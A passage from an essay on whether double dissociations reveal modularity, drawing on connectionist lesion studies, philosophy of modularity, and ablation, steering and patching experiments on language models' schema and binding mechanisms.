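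### Abstract and concrete words

Brain damage can affect the reading of abstract words, such as "truth", and concrete words, such as "chair", in opposite ways. One patient, CAV, read 55% of abstract words correctly and 36% of concrete ones. Another, PW, read 13% of abstract words correctly and 67% of concrete ones. Each patient did better than the other on one kind of word, so this is a double dissociation with crossover. One possible explanation is that the brain has a separate system for each kind.

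Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, produced a similar pattern in a network without such systems. The network learned 40 words, turning each word's spelling into its meaning and then the meaning into a pronunciation. It had 32 units for letters, 98 for features of meaning and 61 for speech sounds, with a layer of ten hidden units at each of the two steps (Bullinaria, 2005, *Connectionist Neuropsychology*). Ten "clean-up" units exchanged signals with the meaning units, which helped the network settle from a rough pattern into a meaning it had learned. Another ten did the same for pronunciation.

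In this network, concrete words had more features of meaning than abstract words. According to *Commentary on Thomas*, the network therefore made better use of the clean-up loop for concrete words and depended more on the direct connections from the spelling for abstract words. Removing direct connections thus impaired abstract words more than concrete words, and removing connections from the clean-up loop did the reverse.

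| Connections removed | Abstract words | Concrete words |
|---|---|---|
| From the spelling units to the hidden units | More impaired | Less impaired |
| To the clean-up units for meaning | Less impaired | More impaired |

Some invented numbers show why this doesn't require a pathway for each kind of word. Let $d$ and $c$ be the fractions of the direct connections and the clean-up loop that still work, and let the scores be

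$$\text{abstract} = 0.7d + 0.3c, \qquad \text{concrete} = 0.3d + 0.7c$$

Losing half the direct connections lowers the abstract score to 65% and the concrete score to 85%. Losing half the clean-up loop lowers the abstract score to 85% and the concrete score to 65%. Both pathways contribute to both kinds of word, but unequally.

The network does have two distinct parts. One carries information from spelling to meaning and the other cleans up the result, and both handle abstract and concrete words alike. A neuropsychologist who inferred separate systems for abstract and concrete words would correctly identify two parts but misunderstand their functions.

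These are only the usual effects of damage to each pathway. Random damage to either pathway can produce either deficit, depending on which connections are lost. Two patients could therefore show a double dissociation after damage to the same pathway, and a researcher with only those two cases would not know how unusual they were.

*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* makes a similar argument about a network with a single route and a single mechanism, attributing its apparent double dissociations to the two tails of a bell curve. Suppose 1,000 random lesions harm two tasks equally on average, and the difference between the scores has a standard deviation of 10 points. About 23 lesions will favour one task by more than 20 points, and about 23 will favour the other by as much. Anyone who reports one lesion from each tail has a double dissociation, even though the lesions favour neither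 task on average.

### Why small networks dissociate

Bullinaria and Chater (1993), in *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, studied an even simpler network, with 8 inputs, 16 hidden units and 8 outputs. They trained it on all 256 strings of eight bits. For 224 of these, the rule was to copy the string. The other 32, which began with 0000 or 1111, were exceptions: the network had to flip the last three bits. They then damaged the network in several ways and counted the strings it got wrong.

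| Damage | Errors on the rule | Errors on the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling all the weights by the same factor | 0.0% | 96.9% |
| Adding noise to the weights | 21.4% | 84.4% |
| Removing one hidden unit | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| Removing another hidden unit | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| Removing one connection | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| Removing another connection | 41.5% | 0.0% |

The last two rows form a double dissociation, even though nobody had divided the network into separate parts for the rule and the exceptions. Bullinaria and Chater considered the network's double dissociations quite weak, especially the half in which the rule fails, because that half is more likely to arise by chance. They also did not think the results refuted the inference from double dissociation to modularity. The network's sixteen hidden units are only twice the minimum for this task, so a single unit or connection can strongly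 affect the output. A brain has far more neurons, so a single neuron is unlikely to matter as much.

They also found that a significance test does a poor job of ruling out chance differences. A network with random weights should get about half the bits wrong on both kinds of string. In 10,000 tests of such networks, differences expected about once by chance occurred 85 times. This is probably because the test treats a network's errors as independent, although the same weights produce all of them. On a task with a different rule, significant differences were rarer than expected by chance, so the size of the problem depends on the task.

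Bullinaria later explained why size matters. Each output unit adds up the contributions of the hidden units. If $x_j$ is the activity of hidden unit $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight of its connection to the output, the unit's share of the total is

$$C_j = \frac{w_j x_j}{\sum_k w_k x_k}$$

An output that should be "on" counts as correct if its total is above 2.2. In a small network, three hidden units might contribute 6, −5 and 3, for a total of 4. Removing the first unit leaves −2, which is wrong, while removing the second leaves 9, which is still correct. Which items fail depends on which unit is removed, so dissociations can occur in any direction. If 100 hidden units contribute about 0.04 each, removing any one of them hardly changes the total.

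Bullinaria compared networks with 30 and 100 hidden units on a task with 200 regular and 20 irregular items. Many contributions were larger than the total they belonged to in the network with 30 units, but very few were in the network with 100. Bullinaria warns that removing these small-scale effects can take tens or even hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units.

Random damage to a large network also shrinks the total $S$. If a fraction $\alpha$ of the units survives, the average contribution stays about the same, so the total falls to roughly $\alpha S$. An item with a total of 6 fails only when $\alpha$ drops below 0.37, while one with a total of 3 fails once $\alpha$ is below 0.73.

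Regular items usually end training with larger totals, because training on one also helps the others. In Bullinaria's reading network, further training on "dint" improved the reading of "tint", while training on "pint" made it worse. Damage therefore tends to destroy irregular items first, and $\alpha$ plays the same role as the shared resource $r$ in Shallice's argument. This produces a single dissociation. Bullinaria and Chater concluded this in 1995 after finding that removing units or connections, shrinking the weights and adding noise all had much the same effect.

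### Is Plaut's network an exception?

Bullinaria argues that Plaut's result is compatible with this account. Damage at each of Plaut's two sites mainly affects one kind of word because of how the words use that site. The opposite deficits appear only because the two sites have different roles. On this reading, the only disagreement is over whether to call the sites modules, and Bullinaria would prefer modellers to avoid the word.

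This is a reasonable account of the average effect of damage at each site. It doesn't directly explain why damage to a single pathway can also produce either deficit. But Plaut's hidden and clean-up layers had only ten units each, so those cases may well be small-scale effects of the kind Bullinaria describes.

Finding only single dissociations in large networks doesn't show that those networks lack modules, either. In a thought experiment, Bullinaria and Chater describe a network with 100 units for long multiplication, 100 for long division and 200 that serve both. A lesion that removes five units at random has a 24% chance of missing the division module entirely, but one that removes 40 has a chance of about one in 200,000. Large random lesions would almost always damage both modules, so nobody would find the dissociation.

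Bullinaria also found a real exception when irregular items are much more frequent in training than regular ones. Frequency protects an item from damage, as regularity does. Bullinaria trained networks with 100 hidden units on 200 regular and 20 irregular items and varied how much more often the irregular ones appeared. At a ratio of about 30 to 1, light damage mostly destroyed the regular items and heavy damage mostly destroyed the irregular ones. How quickly each kind of item failed also depended on whether the damage removed units or connections. With the right amounts of each kind of damage, Bullinaria obtained a double dissociation with crossover in a distributed network without modules.

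To get this result, Bullinaria had to balance two influences carefully by hand and use two types of damage. The same balance may exist in ordinary vocabulary, which would make the setup less contrived than it looks. Languages tend to regularise or lose irregular words that people seldom use, so the irregular words that remain are mostly common ones.

### One setting for two tasks

Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, designed a network in which every unit takes part in both tasks. It computes a sequence of numbers from the equation

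$$x_{n+1} = \lambda x_n (1 - x_{n-1})$$

Plotting each number against the previous one traces a spiral if $\lambda$ is below 2 and a loop if $\lambda$ is above 2. The network draws spirals with $\lambda = 1.95$ and loops with $\lambda = 2.05$. Ganis and Chater replaced each unit with a group of units and each connection with a family of connections, so that no single unit or connection had much influence.

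Damage multiplies $\lambda$ by some factor. The factor is below 1 if the damage removes mostly excitatory connections, and can be above 1 if it removes mostly inhibitory ones.

| Factor | Result when the task is a spiral | Result when the task is a loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no damage) | $\lambda$ = 1.95, spiral | $\lambda$ = 2.05, loop |
| 0.95 | $\lambda$ = 1.85, spiral | $\lambda$ = 1.95, spiral |
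| 1.05 | $\lambda$ = 2.05, loop | $\lambda$ = 2.15, loop |

A factor of 0.95 destroys only the ability to draw loops, and a factor of 1.05 destroys only the ability to draw spirals. Changing one quantity therefore produces a complete double dissociation, as in the memory test where the patients differed only in their readiness to answer "old". This doesn't contradict Bullinaria and Chater's findings, because those concern networks trained on regular and irregular items, and Ganis and Chater built theirs by hand.

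Ganis and Chater note that their network can't draw a loop and a spiral at the same time. They therefore suggest testing whether people can do both tasks at once, but warn that the results can be hard to interpret. A language model passes a version of this test whenever it answers "tennis" to "Tim →", because that answer requires both the right kind of word and the right partner. So a switch between a schema mode and a binding mode is unlikely to explain a double dissociation. There could still be a milder trade-off, in which strengthening one weakens the other.

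### Tasks that share almost everything

An even simpler argument needs no simulation. Chater (2003), in *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, considers two tasks that use the same machinery except for one tiny component each. Applied to schema and binding, with 100 components in all, the diagram would have a long common trunk and two short branches:

- prompt → 98 shared components → component S → kind of answer
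- prompt → the same 98 components → component B → partner

| Component damaged | Schema | Binding |
|---|---|---|
| S | Fails | Spared |
| B | Spared | Fails |
| Any of the other 98 | Impaired | Impaired |

The double dissociation is as clear as possible, even though each function shares 98 of its 99 components with the other. Chater compares this to food allergies. One person may be allergic to prawns but not peanuts, and another to peanuts but not prawns, but nobody concludes that people have a separate digestive system for each food.

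Bullinaria and Chater noted in 1993 that the double dissociation between short-term and long-term memory is compatible with many modules that serve both kinds of memory, plus one extra module for each. So even if a double dissociation shows that each task has some component of its own, it doesn't show how large that component is or what it does.

Chater then gives an example in which the two tasks share every component. An athlete with blisters from the javelin may still be able to put the shot, and an athlete with blisters from the shot may still be able to throw the javelin. Both sports use the whole hand, but they press on different parts of it. Plaut's network has the same kind of unequal reliance.

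In another of Chater's examples, the tasks don't even need to differ in how much they use each component. Writing on a blackboard and picking fruit both normally involve standing up and using the right hand. Someone who injures that hand can pick fruit with the left but can't write, while someone who injures a leg can write sitting down but can't pick fruit. The double dissociation arises only because each task has a backup for a different component. Compensation by other heads could have the same effect in a language model if, after an ablation, it preserved binding but not schema.

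### Searching for a deficit

In the diagram with 100 components, a random lesion of one component produces a dissociation only 2% of the time. A search through all the components would find S and B, but readers of a report that mentioned only those two would not know that lesions of the other 98 produced no dissociation.

*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (October 2026) applied such a search to language models, looking for sets of attention heads whose removal makes a model write like a person with aphasia, a language disorder caused by brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia speak in short, effortful phrases and often leave out function words and endings. People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but convey little. The models had to tell the story of Cinderella or explain how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. A classifier trained on transcripts of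 people with and without aphasia, and on examples of machine gibberish, then classified the answers.

For each model, task and target, the search had three steps:

1. Disable each head on its own, and rank the heads by how probable the classifier then finds the target type of aphasia.
2. Disable heads together in that order, adding one after another until the probability exceeds 50%.
3. Restore any heads that the set can do without while staying above 50%.

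The researchers tried this on seven models, with two tasks and three targets (Broca's aphasia, Wernicke's aphasia and aphasia of any type). The search reached its target in 38 of the 42 settings. An earlier method that chose weights without using the classifier succeeded in two. Human experts agreed with the classifier's label on 90% of the damaged models' answers.

With four more models, there were 13 cases in which the search found both a Broca set and a Wernicke set for the same model and task. If two sets of sizes $|L_1|$ and $|L_2|$ were random draws from a model's $N$ heads, they would share on average

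$$\frac{|L_1|\,|L_2|}{N}$$

heads. Over the 13 pairs, this comes to 165 shared heads, but the actual number was 517. The median overlap was 54% of the smaller set, and it was significantly above chance in 11 of the pairs.

One pair accounts for 220 of the 517 shared heads. In Qwen3.5-4B, which has 896 heads, the Broca set for the sandwich task had 372 heads and the Wernicke set had 228. All but eight of the Wernicke heads were also in the Broca set. The other pairs have 297 shared heads in total, compared with 70 expected by chance.

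The search procedure explains some of the overlap. If removing a head alone didn't change the probability of either type, the search left it tied with other such heads in their original order, so both searches added these heads in the same sequence. Ties account for 134 of the shared heads. Without the tied heads, the sets still share 383, against 156 expected. The rankings were also very similar overall, with a median rank correlation of 0.93. When removing a head made an answer more Broca-like, the removal usually made it more Wernicke-like too.

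The Broca and Wernicke sets produced their target type of aphasia in only 1 of 184 answers to prompts that the search had not used. Yet across all the successful sets, including those for aphasia of any type, the models got a median of 4 out of 15 short comprehension and repetition questions right, down from 8.5. The sets therefore impair language in general, and the type of aphasia is mostly limited to the one answer on which the search found it. This makes it hard to accept the paper's description of the sets as discrete circuits that govern distinct language functions.

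When the researchers tested the successful sets on the other narrative task, the median probability of the target was 0.002, far below 50%. This counts against the objection that the sets failed because the last step of the search leaves many of them barely above 50%, where even a slight change of prompt could push them below it.

Shallice anticipated this problem. Ganis and Chater quote him as saying that damage to a distributed network threatens the inference to modularity only if the choice of neurons doesn't depend on the dissociation to be explained. A stroke meets this condition, but a search that ranks heads by the desired deficit does not. Llama-2-7B-chat has 1,024 heads, which can form about $10^{308}$ different sets. With so many candidates, one may well give the desired answer to a particular prompt, whether or not the heads divide up by function.

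The opposite results also come partly from the measure. The classifier divides 100% probability among its classes, so an answer that is more than 50% Broca can't also be more than 50% Wernicke. Finding one set for each type therefore automatically gives two opposite profiles. Testing for separate functions would require independent scores for grammar and meaning, so that each could remain intact while the other failed.

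The researchers also steered the models, which worked better on new prompts. Each steering vector was the average difference between a model's activations on transcripts from patients of one type and on transcripts from healthy speakers. These are the shares of answers to new prompts that at least one of two experts gave each label:

| Vector added | Labelled Broca-like | Labelled Wernicke-like |
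|---|---|---|
| Broca | 44 of 76 (58%) | 9 of 76 (12%) |
| Wernicke | 13 of 77 (17%) | 44 of 77 (57%) |

The pattern crosses over and also holds on prompts other than the one used to choose the settings, so this result is much stronger than the lesion result. But the Broca and Wernicke vectors point in nearly the same direction, with a median cosine similarity of 0.79 to 0.90 depending on the model and task. Two interventions can therefore have opposite selective effects even when they are mostly the same.

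### Which of these explanations apply to schema and binding?

Several features of the reading networks have no close equivalent here. Transformers have no clean-up loop in which a word's meaning settles over time. Rules, exceptions and their frequencies concern different sets of items stored in a network's weights, whereas the link between Tim and tennis comes from the prompt. If each person in the prompt has both a sport and a food, a single answer shows whether the schema and the binding are right, so the same words test both functions. Differences in frequency become a problem again if an experimenter measures schema and binding on different datasets.

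Another difference is that a language model can't relearn during a patching experiment because its weights stay fixed, so the only recovery to account for is compensation by other components within the same run. Relearning matters because Bullinaria and Chater found that retraining a small network after damage could create, remove or even reverse a dissociation.

Large language models have many more components than those networks, but that doesn't make them fully distributed in Bullinaria's sense. Some of the 144 heads that Vaidyanathan and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small pushed strongly in opposite directions, like the large positive and negative contributions in a small network. Ablating a few influential heads may therefore still produce an accidental dissociation.

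Such accidents are less likely when patching from a donor prompt. Random damage can easily make a model fail, but it is unlikely to change "tennis" to "golf" in one experiment and to "pizza" in another, prompt after prompt. But a search for the best site can still pick one that works only by chance. Besides testing on new prompts, the experimenter could run the same search for a meaningless dissociation, such as failing on one arbitrary half of the prompts and passing on the other. If that search also succeeds, finding sites for schema and binding shows little.

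Unequal reliance and shared machinery don't depend on the type of network or on whether the experimenter ablates or patches. The late MLP outputs that Kim patched could be a component like S, a small last step that favours food words after a shared mechanism has worked out both the task and the pairing. Repeating both patches at every layer would help test this. If only patches near the output are selective, and every earlier patch that has an effect changes both the kind of answer and the partner, the two functions probably share most of their machinery.

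Even if patches were selective throughout the network, they might not show that it has separate modules. Bullinaria discusses Shallice's example of the visual cortex, where damage to different parts causes blindness in different parts of the visual field. This is a double dissociation, although the cortex is a continuous map with no natural boundary between modules. Patching different token positions can produce a similar pattern. When Feng and Steinhardt replaced the activations at Alice's country, the model gave Alice a new city and left Bob's unchanged. Replacing them at Bob's country should do the reverse, but it would be odd to conclude that the model has one module for Alice and another for Bob. The same mechanism could handle both people, with the information about each stored at a different token position.

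## What can a double dissociation establish about modularity in a language model?

Researchers use "modular" for several different claims, and a double dissociation supports some of them much better than others. For schema and binding, the claims run roughly from weakest to strongest:

- Two interventions affect the two functions differently.
- An experimenter can change either function without changing the other.
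- The model carries out the two functions by different computations.
- Those computations take place in different components.
- The components exchange little information.

A double dissociation establishes the claim about different effects and, if the spared cells are convincing, the claim about separate change. It makes the other three claims more plausible, but establishing each of them requires another kind of evidence.

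Different effects alone are easy to find. Someone once asked Henson whether different brain activity for pictures of Chinese and Japanese food would mean that the brain has a module for each cuisine. He replied that one might infer this, but would then have to test whether something like the dishes' colour, sugar or salt content explained the difference. If a person can tell two things apart, their brain must respond to them differently in some way. Likewise, a model that answers "tennis" to one prompt and "pizza" to another must have activations that differ somewhere.

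### Changing one function without the other

*Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules* (Sternberg, 2003) defines two parts of a process as modules if and only if each can change independently of the other. To show this, an experimenter needs one factor that influences part A but not part B, and another that influences B but not A.

One of his examples is an experiment in which a letter or a digit appeared on the left or the right. People used the side to decide which hand to respond with, and the type of character to decide whether to respond at all. The experimenters timed the two decisions using electrical activity over the motor cortex.

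| Change to the task | Delay in choosing a hand | Delay in deciding whether to respond |
|---|---|---|
| Sides and hands paired awkwardly | 121 ms | 3.3 ms |
| Letters and digits harder to tell apart | 2.5 ms | 43 ms |

Sternberg examines the small effects as carefully as the large ones. With six participants, the measured delay of 2.5 ms is compatible with a true effect of up to 15 ms. He recommends an equivalence test, in which the experimenter decides in advance how large an effect would count as negligible and then shows that the true effect is probably smaller. In the invented results for Tim and Anna, the schema patch switched the person on 8% of prompts, and the binding patch switched the kind of answer on 10%. With 100 prompts, both results would pass the test if the limit were 20%, but neither would pass if it were 10%.

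The four cells in this example come from a single task. Sternberg contrasts this with the more common double dissociation between tasks, where an intervention harms performance on one task and spares another. To interpret that pattern, a researcher has to assume which steps each task involves and which the tasks share, and the experiment doesn't test these assumptions. The prompts that give each person a sport and a food meet Sternberg's single-task standard, unlike experiments that compare translation with copying or short demonstrations with long texts.

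Henson's paper is a reply to a later statement of Sternberg's method. His main objection concerns experiments with a single measure. Suppose the schema patch raises the score of "sushi" by 2 logits, the binding patch raises it by 3, and both together raise it by 5. Two independent mechanisms would explain why the effects add up, but so would a single mechanism that takes a weighted sum of its inputs. If $F$ and $G$ are the two inputs and $u$, $v$ and $w$ are constants, its effect on the score is

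$$M = w\,(uF + vG)$$

which is additive too. Separate modules can produce additive effects, but additive effects don't imply separate modules. Even an interaction that crosses over is no help with only one measure, because a single module can respond to its input in a nonlinear way.

With two measures, the disagreement mostly disappears. Henson accepts that selective effects of two factors on two measures are evidence against a single module, provided one also accepts that each factor really has no effect on the other measure. But the experiment should also apply both patches together, because they might only move the model in opposite directions along a single dimension, from "tennis" towards "pizza" or towards "golf". In that case the two patches would cancel and give "tennis", so an answer of "sushi" rules this out.

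### Different computations

Even "sushi" is compatible with a single computation. Suppose the model stores what the prompt tells it in a form equivalent to this table, and one lookup step takes a row and a column and returns the entry:

| | Sport | Food |
|---|---|---|
| Tim | tennis | pizza |
| Anna | golf | sushi |

Changing the column gives "pizza", changing the row gives "golf", and changing both gives "sushi". Patching the two inputs would produce a perfect double dissociation, even though the model performs only one operation. The patches would show that the kind of answer and the person are separate variables.

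To find evidence that the model computes the two variables differently, an experimenter has to examine how it arrives at each one. For instance, the model might get the column from the answers in the demonstrations and the row by matching the name in the query to a name in the list. This account predicts intermediate results, each of which the experimenter can check by patching at earlier layers.

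Henson explains why a dissociation may not appear where the difference arises. In his example, two late brain regions perform the same computation but receive different inputs from earlier modules. Their activity can then dissociate, and one can conclude only that there are two modules somewhere in those regions or before them. If later regions send signals back, the two modules could be anywhere in the network. The problem is less severe in a transformer, because later layers can't influence earlier ones while the model predicts a token. Henson also worries that brain scanners may miss the activity that would settle the question, whereas an experimenter can record every activation in a model.

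### Different components

Sternberg distinguishes processes from processors, which are the parts of a machine. A flow chart shows how processes follow one another, while a circuit diagram shows how the parts connect. If two processes can be changed separately, that is evidence that they are distinct in the flow chart, but the same parts may implement both.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) defines a strongly localised system as one whose circuitry is fairly limited in extent and serves that system alone. A double dissociation supplies two candidate sites. The experimenter then has to show that they don't overlap, that the model needs them, and that they do little else. To show that they do little else, the experimenter has to test the supposed schema heads on tasks that don't involve the schema, so an experiment on schema and binding alone isn't enough.

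The claim about separate change can be true when the claim about separate components is false, and vice versa. Feng and Steinhardt exchanged the binding tags on two countries while leaving the countries themselves in place, so two kinds of information at the same token could be changed separately. Sternberg gives the opposite case, in which a specialised region might supply attention to several other processes. Any change in the region would also change those processes, so the region would be a distinct component that could not be modified separately.

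### Little exchange of information

*Modularity of Mind* (Fodor, 1983) gives the best-known and most demanding account of modules. It lists nine properties that modular systems are likely to have, including a narrow subject matter, fast and automatic operation, a fixed place in the brain and characteristic patterns of breakdown. To count as modular, a system must have most of them to an appreciable degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, informational encapsulation comes closest of the nine to being essential. An encapsulated system can't draw on information stored elsewhere while it processes its input.

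The standard example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads on their ends. They still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, so the visual system apparently can't use what that person knows.

An encapsulated binding mechanism would link Tim with his items in the same way whatever the rest of the prompt contained. A double dissociation shows that one change, from sports to foods, left the person unchanged. It doesn't rule out other information affecting the mechanism. To test for encapsulation, the experimenter would have to vary many things outside the mechanism, such as the language of the prompt, the type of task, and whether the model already associates the name with a different sport. If the mechanism is encapsulated, the pointer to Tim should stay the same each time. A more direct test is to cut the connections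 into the mechanism and check that it still works.

All the components of a transformer share the residual stream, so a model would have to learn encapsulation in training. In Feng and Steinhardt's experiment, borrowed tags worked less well when they came from a different task, which suggests that binding is at best partly encapsulated.

If two supposed modules exchange information, the researcher may also have drawn the boundary between them in the wrong place. When people are played "ba" while watching someone say "ga", they often hear "da". This could mean that hearing isn't encapsulated, or that speech perception is a single encapsulated system that takes in both sound and sight. Likewise, if a model's binding heads use the schema, one could say that binding isn't encapsulated, or that schema and binding are inputs to one larger module. Sternberg leaves open whether encapsulation and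 separate change are equivalent. Under the definitions above they aren't, because the lookup step needs both of its inputs for every answer even though each can be changed separately.

### How strong is the inference?

Clark Glymour argued in 1994 that patterns of impairment may not reveal how the mind is organised, because different designs can produce the same pattern. Davies, who never claimed that double dissociations prove anything, replies that they need only shift the balance of support between competing theories. On this view, a double dissociation between schema and binding would be strong evidence against a single quantity controlling both, but hardly any evidence against a lookup with two inputs.

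Machery (2012), in *Dissociations in Neuropsychology and Cognitive Neuroscience*, instead defends the inference by comparing it with an alternative. Neuroscientists often infer differences in mental processes from differences in brain activity, as Henson recommends. Machery argues that these inferences are weaker than those based on dissociations. If the same holds for language models, a double dissociation produced by interventions should be stronger evidence than a finding that classifiers decode schema and binding from different layers. That seems right, because a classifier can decode information that the model never uses.

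Guy Van Orden, Bruce Pennington and Gregory Stone reject the inference from double dissociations to modules. In *What Do Double Dissociations Prove?* (2001), they argue that the search for dissociations takes modularity for granted. Researchers look for pure cases, in which damage has affected only one module. But they need a theory of the modules to decide which cases are pure, and when a case doesn't fit, they can exclude it or add another module. In reading, the paper's main example, this has led to ever longer lists of exclusions and more modules.

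The same thing could happen with language models. If a binding patch sometimes changes the kind of answer, the experimenter can call the site impure and look for a narrower one. If it works for the first person in a list but not for the fifth, the experimenter can divide binding into two mechanisms. Either step may be correct, but an experimenter who always takes one of them will never find evidence against modularity.

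Sternberg partly answers the objection of Van Orden and colleagues, because his test for modularity can fail. If every factor that changes A also changes B, the two aren't modules on his definition. This answer works only if the experimenter fixes the sites, the measures and the limit for a negligible effect before the test. The objection is therefore much stronger against an open-ended search than against a test on new prompts.

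### Three models that fit the same four cells

Suppose an experiment passes that test. The schema patch changes "tennis" to "pizza", the binding patch changes it to "golf", and applying both patches changes it to "sushi". At least three kinds of mechanism could produce these results.

Suppose a model has two separate components. One adds a point to the score of every sport, and the other adds a point to each of Tim's items. "Tennis" gets two points, "pizza" and "golf" get one each, and "sushi" gets none. If a patch makes the first component add its point to foods instead, "pizza" scores highest, and if a patch makes the second add its point to Anna's items instead, "golf" does.

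Suppose the same heads write both variables into the residual stream, in different directions. Let the first coordinate of their output be 1 for a sport and −1 for a food, and the second be 1 for the first person listed and −1 for the second person. The recipient's output is $(1, 1)$ and the donor's is $(-1, -1)$. Copying only the first coordinate gives $(-1, 1)$, which means "pizza", and copying only the second gives $(1, -1)$, which means "golf". This account fits the four cells only if the patches are restricted to chosen directions or add vectors that point along them.

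In a sequential process, the model first identifies the requested category as sport, then looks up Tim's sport. If a patch replaces "sport" with "food", the lookup still works and returns Tim's food, "pizza". Patching the lookup changes the answer to "golf", which is still a sport because the schema is unaffected.

A double dissociation that comes from patching is much weaker evidence against a sequence than one that comes from brain damage, as in the patient KF, who was strong evidence against a sequence in human memory. As Davies explains, neuropsychologists assume that brain damage can remove or impair components but can't add new ones. A patch from a donor prompt does add something. It replaces the "sport" schema with a working "food" schema, which gives the later stage all it needs, so a sequence can pass the test.

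Each model makes a prediction that the others don't.

1. To test for separate components, ablate the schema components, along with any others that compensate for them. If the two functions have separate components, the model will stop favouring sports over foods but will still prefer Tim's items to Anna's. On the other two models, it will lose both preferences.
2. To test for two directions, copy the whole output of the schema components from a donor that differs in both kind and person. If the same components carry both variables, the answer will be "sushi". On the other two models, it will be "pizza".
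3. To test for a sequence, subtract the schema components' output from what the binding components read, but leave it in the stream that continues to the final layer. If binding depends on the schema, the model will lose its preference for Tim's items. If the components are separate, the answer will still be "tennis".

| Experiment | Separate components | Two directions | Sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
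| Ablate the schema components | Still prefers Tim's items | No preference | No preference |
| Copy their whole output from the donor | "Pizza" | "Sushi" | "Pizza" |
| Hide their output from the binding components | "Tennis" | Not possible, as they are the same components | No preference for Tim's items |

The layers provide another clue, because the sequence is impossible if all the binding components come before the schema components.

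The results may be less clear-cut than those in the table. Models have more than one way to retrieve a partner, and one may depend on the schema while another doesn't. Hiding the schema would then weaken the preference for Tim's items but not eliminate it. Separate components could also depend on much of the same computation earlier in the network, which none of the three experiments would detect. Ablating components and hiding their output can both create states that no prompt would produce, so both need the usual controls.

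### How this differs from brain research

No neuropsychologist could have run these three experiments on HM or KF. Surgeons couldn't undo HM's operation, and nobody chose the site of KF's injury. But an experimenter can patch a model at an exact site, remove the patch, apply another one to the same prompt, and then apply both, so the same model can serve as both patients and as the healthy control.

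The drawback of this freedom is that the experimenter also decides what counts as a part. Attention heads are units because engineers built the model that way, and a function may occupy half a head or be spread over twenty. The choice of directions is even less constrained. In the model with two directions, one can describe the same plane with diagonal axes, so that moving along one changes "tennis" to "sushi" and moving along the other changes "pizza" to "golf". Interventions along these axes would also dissociate two functions, though no one would have thought to name them.

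Continuous maps in the brain, such as the map of the visual field, raise the same difficulty. Henson discusses the map for pitch, which one could describe as many modules, each tuned to its own pitch, or as one module for pitch in general. He thinks the choice depends on the level of description. A claim that schema and binding are separate modules should therefore specify the level, such as heads, layers or directions.

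Searching for two sites instead of one also raises the risk of finding a dissociation by chance. Even with one head per site, 1,024 heads give more than a million ordered pairs, so if one pair in 100,000 showed a dissociation by chance, the search would find about ten.

Brain researchers also select their sites, though from fewer candidates. Sternberg describes a brain-scanning study in which people judged whether a number was larger or smaller than 65. The number appeared as a numeral or a word, and was either close to 65 or far from it. Nine brain regions responded to the notation and seven to the distance, mostly without responding to the other factor. But the researchers seem to have included a region in the distance group only if notation didn't alter the effect of distance there, which would make the separation look cleaner. When Sternberg analysed the nine notation regions himself,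 he found that distance also mattered in three of them. He says that how to interpret a brain with some selective regions and others that respond to both factors is an important unresolved issue. The same question will arise for any model in which some sites change only the schema, some change only the binding and many change both. Readers can consider it only if the experimenter also reports the mixed sites.
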